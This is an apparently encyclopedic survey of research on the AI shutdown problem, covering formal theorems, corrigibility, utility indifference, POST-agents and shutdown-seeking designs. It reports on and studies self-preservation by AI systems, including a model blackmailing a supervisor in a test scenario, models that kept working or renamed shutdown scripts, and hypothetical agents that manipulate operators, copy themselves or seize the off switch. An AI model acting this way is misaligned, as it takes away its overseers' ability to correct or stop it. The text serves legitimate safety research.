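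Earlier tripwire proposals required designers to specify a condition that the system must not violate, but a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around any such condition. An agent with negative rewards would not need one, because it would have its own reason to stop. Once it was competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further towards superintelligence.

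Martin and colleagues call this proposal tentative. They warn that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. Proposals from 2024 onwards go into much more detail about how an agent with such a goal might be useful and safe.

The theorem doesn't show that the tripwire would work at the right moment. The agent on the cliff jumps at the first step, before it has done anything useful, because it already knows the fall is deadly. If the agent couldn't find an easy way to die, it might look for a destructive one.

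Theorem 8 also doesn't apply directly to AIXI. Some of the environments AIXI considers continue after any action, so it never treats an action as certain to kill it. With negative rewards, AIXI would still have a reason to prefer actions that seemed likely to be fatal. But if it survived an attempt, it would become less confident that the same method could work.

### From AIXI to systems that can be built

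Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no computer can run AIXI. If one could, a programmer could write an environment that contains a copy of AIXI and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy would do. If the agent ever does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But it would also consider this environment, with a weight above zero, and so calculate that deviating would bring more reward. It would then not be following the best policy, which contradicts its definition.

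A program can approach a nearly optimal version of AIXI by revising its answer indefinitely, but it can't determine when the answer is close enough. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently from the ones in their theorems.

The missing probability may also have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that gets stuck in a loop has stopped making predictions, and they suggest treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, which an agent could handle by assuming the worst.

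Under this pessimistic rule, the agent on the cliff no longer jumps. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst that can follow the jump is a reward of 0 forever, so jumping is worth 0, as before. When they range from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, so jumping is worth −10 and staying is worth −4, and the agent stays. These values are the same as with an explicit death state whose reward shifts with the others.

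The pessimistic rule can also make an agent take more risks. In the perilous environment the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst outcome after the predictions end is a reward of 1 forever. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, more than playing safe. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Another option is to ignore the environments that have stopped making predictions and rescale the rest, which leaves no probability of death.

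Unlike any real machine, AIXI also stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. A real system runs on a computer that people can damage, reprogram or switch off and on again, and the theorems don't cover an agent that is restarted with altered code.

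The reward range has the same effect in ordinary reinforcement learning when a task has terminal states, as in the cases of the agent with the pit and the imitation-learning agents. In such tasks, the designer can see why the ending is worth zero and assign it a different value.

The theorems are much less useful for predicting how a language model will respond to shutdown. They assume an agent that maximises reward, and Turner argues that training doesn't usually produce one. Researchers therefore measure the behaviour directly. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of shutdown requests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on another.

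## 2015–2026: why agents with goals may block or cause their own shutdown

In Martin and colleagues' theorems, death is worth zero, so an agent avoids it if staying alive is worth more than zero and seeks it if staying alive is worth less. A designer who installs an off switch can give shutdown a different value. If that value is too low, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the switch, and if it is too high, a reason to make them use it.

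### What a corrigible agent would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system has to meet at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system tends to repair it, or at least reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

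Most goals give an agent reasons to violate these conditions. A cleaning robot can't clean after someone turns it off. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it also has a reason to resist a new goal, so it may benefit from hiding how its goal differs from the one its programmers intended.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deception or for blocking its shutdown button would still benefit from deceiving people, so it would search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

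A programmer could also leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has to learn what people want. In one example, the agent has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and the programmers expect to stop any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. But the agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and it would then resist anyone who tried to turn it off to prevent it from drugging people.

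### Choosing a value for shutdown

Soares and colleagues studied a small, three-step version of the problem. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function combines U_N, which describes its normal task and applies if nobody presses the button, with U_S, which rewards shutting down and applies if someone does.

The combined function should make the agent shut down when the button is pressed, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. It should encourage the agent to build other systems only if they would shut down too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal task.

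Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent. The programmers press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. If shutdown is worth 6, leaving the button alone scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. The table shows the other scores.

| What the agent does | Probability of a press | Shutdown worth 6 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 12 |
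|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Tries to prevent a press | 0.1 | 9.6 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Tries to cause a press | 0.9 | 6.4 | 10 | 11.8 |

The agent tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed when shutdown is worth 6, which is less than the value of continuing to run, and tries to get it pressed when shutdown is worth 12, which is more. The incentive disappears only when the two outcomes have equal value. An agent that wants the button pressed but can't reach it could be especially dangerous, because it might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

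In this example, manipulation does not reduce the value of staying on. If it reduced that value by 1, the agent would leave the button alone as long as shutdown was worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If it reduced the value by only 0.1, the range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that, however large the reduction, the agent will prevent a press if shutdown is worth little enough and cause one if it is worth enough.

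A fixed shutdown value is also hard to keep right. If the agent wins a lottery and can achieve far more of its normal goal, staying on might become worth 20. A shutdown value of 10, which was exactly right before, would be far too low.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person in a room, ready to detonate explosives at the slightest hint of betrayal by an AI with uncertain motives. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

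Soares and colleagues' version adds a correction to the agent's utility after a press. For a first action a, the correction is

C(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without the press. The second removes whatever it expects to gain from shutting down. If staying on is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 6, the correction is 4. After the lottery win it is 14, so the two outcomes remain equal.

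Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after the button is pressed and won't give up any of its normal utility to make a press more or less likely. Until it observes whether a press has occurred, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press the button. This causes two problems.

The agent has no reason to make the systems it builds obey the button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt after a press would take a little extra work and lower its normal utility from 10 to 9.99. Without that work, the machines would keep running after a press, and U_S would fall from 6 to −1,000. The correction would then rise from 3.99 to 1,010 to make up the difference. The agent skips the work because it expects a utility of 10 without it and 9.99 with it, whether or not the button is pressed.

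The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after a bad result, so that its programmers would press the button.

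Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might solve the coin problem. They considered the machinery problem harder, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent.

The meaning of "shut down" is unclear once an agent has started work in the world. If it stops controlling its machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

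### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues' results apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a related result for a wider class of agents. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press but not what happens after a press or without one. The theorem requires the agent to meet six conditions:

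- **Option set independence:** its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- **Backward induction:** it predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and judges its present options accordingly.
- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** it is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
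- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:** it doesn't care if probability moves from one prospect to another that it finds equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Better chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher probability of X to a higher probability of Y.

An agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses the shutdown button reliably tries to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press reliably tries to cause one. Thornley calls these agents shutdown-averse and shutdown-seeking.

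The proof works much like the table. Backward induction lets the agent treat each option as a gamble with two outcomes, a press or no press. The indifference conditions ensure that each outcome is equally good whichever option the agent chooses, so only the probabilities matter. The better-chances condition then implies that the agent picks the option most likely to produce the outcome it prefers.

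The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's second theorem shows why such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects, it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short life or a long one. If it prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length, each short life can tie with at most one long life. At most six of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one can therefore be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

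Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent can be willing to manipulate the button even though doing so usually takes time and energy, which might deter a less patient agent. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down before or after a day on which it learns nothing. It then prefers spending today preventing a shutdown and discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 facts today and shutting down. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to control the button, but an agent with little patience isn't much use.

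Thornley examined ways to break the conditions. Utility indifference breaks option set independence, but it has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, but it might learn too narrow a lesson, such as not to block a person's path to the button, and still build a decoy button, mislead the person or get another agent to block the path. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an exceptional opportunity.

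### Agents that don't compare lives of different length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed giving up completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. A POST-agent prefers some short lives to other short lives and some long lives to other long lives, but has no preference between a short life and a long one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

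This lack of preference differs from a tie because improving one option doesn't create a preference for it. Thornley compares it to choosing ice cream. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and still do so when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Similarly, no improvement to a long life makes a POST-agent prefer it to a short one.

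Suppose preventing a press lowers the score of the agent from the table by 1 point whether it stays on or not. Staying on is then worth 9 instead of 10, and shutdown 5 instead of 6. An ordinary agent still tries to prevent the press, because 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6 is more than 8. A POST-agent compares shutdown with shutdown and staying on with staying on. Preventing a press makes it worse off in both comparisons, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. If manipulation didn't lower its score, the agent would have no reason to prevent a press or to leave the button alone.

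The proposal doesn't depend on giving the agent the right goal. Thornley argues that even an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would allow shutdown if it had no preference between lives of different lengths. A general aversion to resisting shutdown is harder to teach, because it depends on human judgements about what counts as resistance. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts, but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't.

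One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could make a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

To teach an agent to choose lengths at random, developers can give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same one. For example, suppose an agent plays two games and can earn 1 point in each, but only 0.9 in the second if both are the same length. Choosing the long game both times earns 1.9. The agent can't remember its earlier choice, so it can't alternate deliberately, but tossing a coin before each game earns 1.95 on average. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues had already used such a reward to train simple agents in grid worlds.

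Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. In the grid worlds, agents collect coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the formulas for the two main measures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Neutrality is

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length.

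The grid-world agents scored higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward, by 11% with one learning algorithm and 18% with another. The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay a cost to influence when they were shut down. According to the researchers' summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the training roughly halved the average probability of paying. Qwen's dropped to 0.30, compared with 0.62 before, and Llama's to 0.23, compared with 0.42. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

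These results fall short of the theory, under which a POST-agent should never give anything up to change how long it runs. Qwen would almost never do so if it always gave its most likely answer, but it would still do so about 30% of the time if it sampled its answers according to their probabilities, as language models usually do.

### Language models that kept solving problems

The language models in these experiments received training meant to change their attitude to shutdown. Other researchers have tested models as their developers released them. In one case that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

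Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). The models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

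According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt said to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and in 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

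The instructions in the original test conflicted because shutting down prevented the model from finishing its assigned work. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined whether this conflict was enough to explain the resistance. They rebuilt an earlier version of the test and ran it 1,000 times with each of several prompts. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied.

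| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

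Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted only the 7% of runs in which Gemini immediately ran the command as successes, so the other 93% did not necessarily involve sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script. When it had the advance warning, it sometimes tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs of each. Zero failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the clearer prompts from Schlatter's team worked less well than their own in their version of the test. Their prompt also told the model exactly how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped running commands altogether, believing this was how to accept shutdown.

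Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. They also found signs that Gemini suspected a test. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

The two teams largely agree on the cause, as the title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper suggests, but there is still disagreement about what it means. In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning in the way safety researchers worry about, even if a clear order can override it. One of the authors replied that explaining the results requires such reasoning only about the task at hand, and that they give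 no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation.

Thornley's theorem doesn't require a survival drive. A model that prefers finishing its maths problems to leaving them unfinished has the preference the theorem needs. A clear order can remove that preference only if the model recognises that the order applies and gives it enough weight.

### Shutdown requests in recorded work

All of these runs used one kind of maths task. ShutdownMod, which Biyani and colleagues introduced in October 2026, can turn almost any recording of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test. It cuts the recording at a chosen point, inserts a shutdown request and passes the conversation to the model under test. The model can then stop, postpone shutdown, refuse or carry on working. It can also check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

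The researchers used 50 recordings each of bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and real developers' conversations from SWE-chat. They tested seven models with six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

Doubts about the request explain only some of these failures. On SWE-chat, 61% of them came after the model had checked the signature and been told it was genuine. Some models explicitly put the task first or kept going to finish work that was nearly done. Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget, which limits how much text it can process, as a reason to finish the repair quickly, although the message told it to stop.

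The researchers also ran tests with no signature check. In a separate experiment, they hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read. A model should ignore such a request, since anyone who can edit the file could have written it. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with signature check | Without signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
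|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, models that reliably obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored its operator but stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests. Qwen stopped for none of them and ignored its operator almost half the time. Frequent non-compliance can therefore reflect caution about who is giving the order. Fable 5's non-compliance rate fell from 23% to zero with the signature check.

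ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The test also covers only goals given in the prompt, and a model might resist more strongly if it had acquired its goal in training.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. He disputes the narrower claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This claim often appears in arguments that AI could destroy humanity.

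Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's preference in a similar way, because the request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will also value complying for its own sake.

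The numbers from the earlier table can illustrate how this could work. Before the request, staying on is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 6, so the agent tries to prevent a button press. Suppose the request convinces it that staying on has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, worth −100 under its own goal. Staying on is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the agent prefers to shut down. It would prefer this whenever it estimated the chance of disaster at more than about 3.6%.

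The best reply is that this argument works only if the agent's goal counts the disaster as a loss. If an agent cares only about paperclips, a warning that people will die doesn't lower the value of staying on unless their deaths would also reduce the number of paperclips. The agent in Soares and colleagues' drug example could understand why people wanted to turn it off and still resist them. Thorstad accepts that such an agent wouldn't respond to the warning, but replies that its indifference to human wishes is an extra assumption that needs its own defence. An agent can fall short of doing everything people want and still respond to an urgent warning.

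Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem concerns an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. Suppose shutting down gives a single reward of 50, while the other state gives 3 per visit and the agent can make the equivalent of ten visits after discounting. Shutting down is better, by 50 to 30. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on better, by 500 to 3.

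Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. With nine such states to return to, each has nine counterparts. If training makes all of these reward functions equally likely, the agent will favour shutdown at most one time in ten. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models generalise from familiar situations to new ones. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

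Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence weak. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which the model could carry on without causing serious harm. Once the prompt told models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

ShutdownMod, which appeared four months after Thorstad's paper, answers part of this criticism. It found non-compliance across several models and three kinds of work, sometimes after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. It also supports Thorstad's point about clarity, since the signature check made most models much more compliant. When GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 could check the signature, their non-compliance rates were at or below 0.3% on all three sources. A 0.3% rate would still mean 3,000 failures in a million requests, but none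 of these tests involved a catastrophe.

Thorstad's last objection is that POST-agents have a high "safety tax", meaning they perform much worse in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button for a longer game and collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Both agents score 100% for usefulness, because that measure compares each game only with others of the same length. The gains of 11% and 18% in Cullen and colleagues' grid worlds therefore don't include this loss.

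Thorstad compares a POST-agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and would be better off in both cases if they hadn't paid their taxes. This person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST-agent similarly overlooks its own influence on how long it runs, but Thornley intends this, because an agent that acts on that influence has a reason to resist shutdown. People can still let a POST-agent run for as long as they like, and it will do the best work it can in that time. The design makes an agent less useful mainly for tasks where it has to keep itself running. A cleaning robot with these preferences would have no reason to stop cleaning for ten minutes to recharge its battery, so its owner would have to plug it in.

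## 2024–2026: proposals to make shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose deliberately building an agent that wants to be shut down. The idea is close to Martin and colleagues' 2016 suggestion of using negative rewards as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues treated an agent as a failure if it wanted its shutdown button pressed, and Thornley proved that an agent that prefers being off will reliably try to cause a press.

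Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, point out that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson propose to solve this by putting a barrier between the AI and the off switch, and removing the barrier once the AI has done something people value.

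Most attempts to choose a safe goal involve finding one that matches what people want, which is hard to describe and achieve. Shutdown is easy to describe, and an AI with access to its own off switch can achieve it in one step. People benefit only from the work the AI does to reach that goal. Goldstein and Robinson call this approach "beneficial goal misalignment".

### A button in a safe

In one example, developers worry that an AI might learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code, and offer to open the safe if the AI completes certain tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it can break the code, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the same skill against people.

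Developers can set a different barrier for each ability. If they worry about internet access, they can store the shutdown procedure on a website. If they worry about disobedience, they can order the AI not to shut down, so that it has to disobey to reach its goal.

The barrier has to make work the better option. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the AI and loses 1% of its remaining value with each hour of delay. If the developers open the safe after 100 hours of work, working is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the AI attacks the lock instead, with a probability p of opening it in each hour, its efforts are worth

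0.99p/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1%, attacking the lock is worth 0.09, so the AI does the job. With p = 1%, attacking is worth 0.50, so the AI attacks. The switch happens at about p = 0.6%. If the job took only ten hours, the AI would keep working until p was nearly 10%.

### What the goal is supposed to make easier

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than other safe goals. A developer could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold. They could train the AI by putting a shutdown button in its training environment and giving a large reward for every press. The same goal would suit any job, whereas a safe goal for an AI that makes paperclips may not help anyone design one that runs a business.

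Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a blog post prompted by the list of specification gaming cases, makes the same argument and proposes testing whether an AI has the goal by giving it an opportunity to shut itself down. An AI that was only pretending would have to shut itself down to pass, which would be a large sacrifice unless it expected people to restart it.

The goal of shutting down should also give an AI less reason to gather power. Suppose an AI has to make at least 1,000 paperclips and is never completely certain of anything. After making a million, it may be 99.999% confident that it has succeeded, but it can raise that figure by making more or checking again, so it keeps using resources. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure it has succeeded, and it can't wrongly believe that it has,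 because an AI that is still thinking isn't off.

An AI that feared people would prevent a second attempt at shutdown might still try to disempower them before its first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block such a plan, so trying to shut down directly would be more reliable. They add that people who noticed the plan could let the AI shut down. But that would make a power grab more attractive, because the AI would get what it wants even if people caught it.

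The third claimed benefit is that the goal acts as a tripwire, because an AI that learns to hack switches itself off and developers don't have to watch for signs of hacking. One worry is that the goal encourages an AI to learn dangerous skills. Goldstein and Robinson answer that such skills help with most goals, so other AIs have much the same incentive to learn them. This AI, they argue, would use them only to shut down. If it shuts down before doing any work, the developers learn that the barrier was too weak and can try again.

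Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a dangerous AI could behave well during testing to get itself released, and that an AI whose goals changed later could lose the goal of shutting down. A shutdown-seeking AI may also resist attempts to give it a different goal, because a new goal would make it less likely to shut down. They accept this resistance because people could still switch the AI off.

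### A weak barrier inside a strong one

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't shut down. A 2023 forum post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, had already suggested the same order of goals. Its title refers to a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist.

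The AI sits inside two nested barriers, with a simple, reliable shutdown button between them. The outer barrier is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry people also lets the AI reach the button. For example, the inner barrier could open when the AI visits a certain website, in case it gains unrestricted access to the web. To guard against manipulation, the developers could use puzzles about what other people think, as long as these are easier than manipulating someone.

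Other tripwires monitor an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions, which it may try to hide, whereas Conitzer's AI is designed to try to set off the tripwire because its goal is to be shut down. Developers can also combine this method with others by making the secondary goal as safe as they can and keeping the shutdown goal in case the secondary goal is still unsafe.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the method works under strong assumptions. An AI is represented by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list c, there has to be a list a with lower scores, such that:

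1. any AI with scores of at least a can get through the inner barrier;
2. developers at some point test an AI with scores b, between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one;
3. that AI immediately goes through the barrier and presses the button;
4. the developers then stop creating stronger AIs.

Under these assumptions, nobody creates a dangerous AI, because a weaker one shuts down first and the developers stop. Suppose hacking becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and an AI can get through the inner barrier at 40. If the developers plan to build systems that score 30, 50 and 70 in turn, the one at 50 shuts down and they never build the one at 70. If they go straight from 30 to 70, they get no warning. Conitzer offers the proof mainly to show how many conditions must hold.

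### Misbehaving to get switched off

An AI that wants people to switch it off has a reason to manipulate them. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the AI would only shut itself down.

Readers on the forum where the draft appeared objected that the manipulation could itself be the harm. If the job is difficult, an AI may reach shutdown sooner by doing something terrible than by finishing its work. One reader suggested committing to shut the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. Another replied by comparing two AIs that threaten to blow up a building. The risk of being switched off discourages the one that demands money for a staple factory, but switching off the one that demands shutdown gives it what it asked for.

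The published version instead proposes what Goldstein and Robinson call slow shutdown. If the AI misbehaves, people reduce its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. In the example of the safe, frightening the developers into switching the AI off within an hour is worth 0.99 to the AI, compared with 0.37 for working. If misbehaviour leads to 200 hours in this reduced state before full shutdown, it is worth 0.13, so the AI chooses to work.

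This depends on people recognising the misbehaviour and reacting before it does serious damage. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a badly designed environment could make the AI unsafe or useless, but they argue that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible. A developer who wants to rely on the method still needs an environment that works.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving other goals to the systems that people use. Those systems would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but they would also lack a tripwire.

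Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires that an agent never try to get the shutdown button pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A shutdown-seeking AI, however, would also encourage shutdown when there was no catastrophe to prevent.

### The button, the restart and the copies

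An AI trained to press a shutdown button may come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. It would then have a reason to disable the button's effect so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal of shutdown more deeply into the learning process, for instance through the negative rewards in Martin and colleagues' theorem.

Conitzer points out that an AI that cares only about being off might choose a disastrous method, such as blowing up the world. The goal could instead be to shut down by pressing the shutdown button. This wording rules out such methods, but the AI still has to learn both to shut down and to do it by pressing the button.

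People can also restart an AI. One that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think that an AI that wants a permanent shutdown may have less reason to do this. Readers of their draft objected that such an AI would benefit from making sure nobody could ever restart it. One suggested that it might start a nuclear war. An AI that learned to maximise its number of shutdowns would also have a reason to control the on switch.

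Copies raise a similar problem. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that considered itself identical with all its copies might try to destroy the whole world to shut them all down. In the comments on the draft, the writer gwern asked what "itself" would mean for a language model. Many copies can run at once, people can retrain or combine them, and a model can write code to train new variants.

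Goldstein replied that an AI with human-level general intelligence would probably have some concept of itself. For agents that store their experiences in a text memory, he suggested defining shutdown as adding nothing more to that memory. But gwern answered that such an agent could still act without adding to its memory, for example by writing programs that copy it to other computers.

A shutdown-seeking AI might also build AIs with other goals. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to worry about losing control of them, as people do, and therefore to make them shutdown-seeking too. One reader of the draft gave a counterexample in which an AI earns its shutdown by building a research assistant. The assistant only has to behave well until people have checked it and let the first AI shut down. After that, it can pursue its real goal without its maker there to control it.

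An AI that could reach the button might still put off pressing it so that it can help other AIs shut down. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what the action would be evidence for, and helping similar AIs would be evidence that they will help it too. Conitzer suggests that giving an AI the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might remove this incentive.

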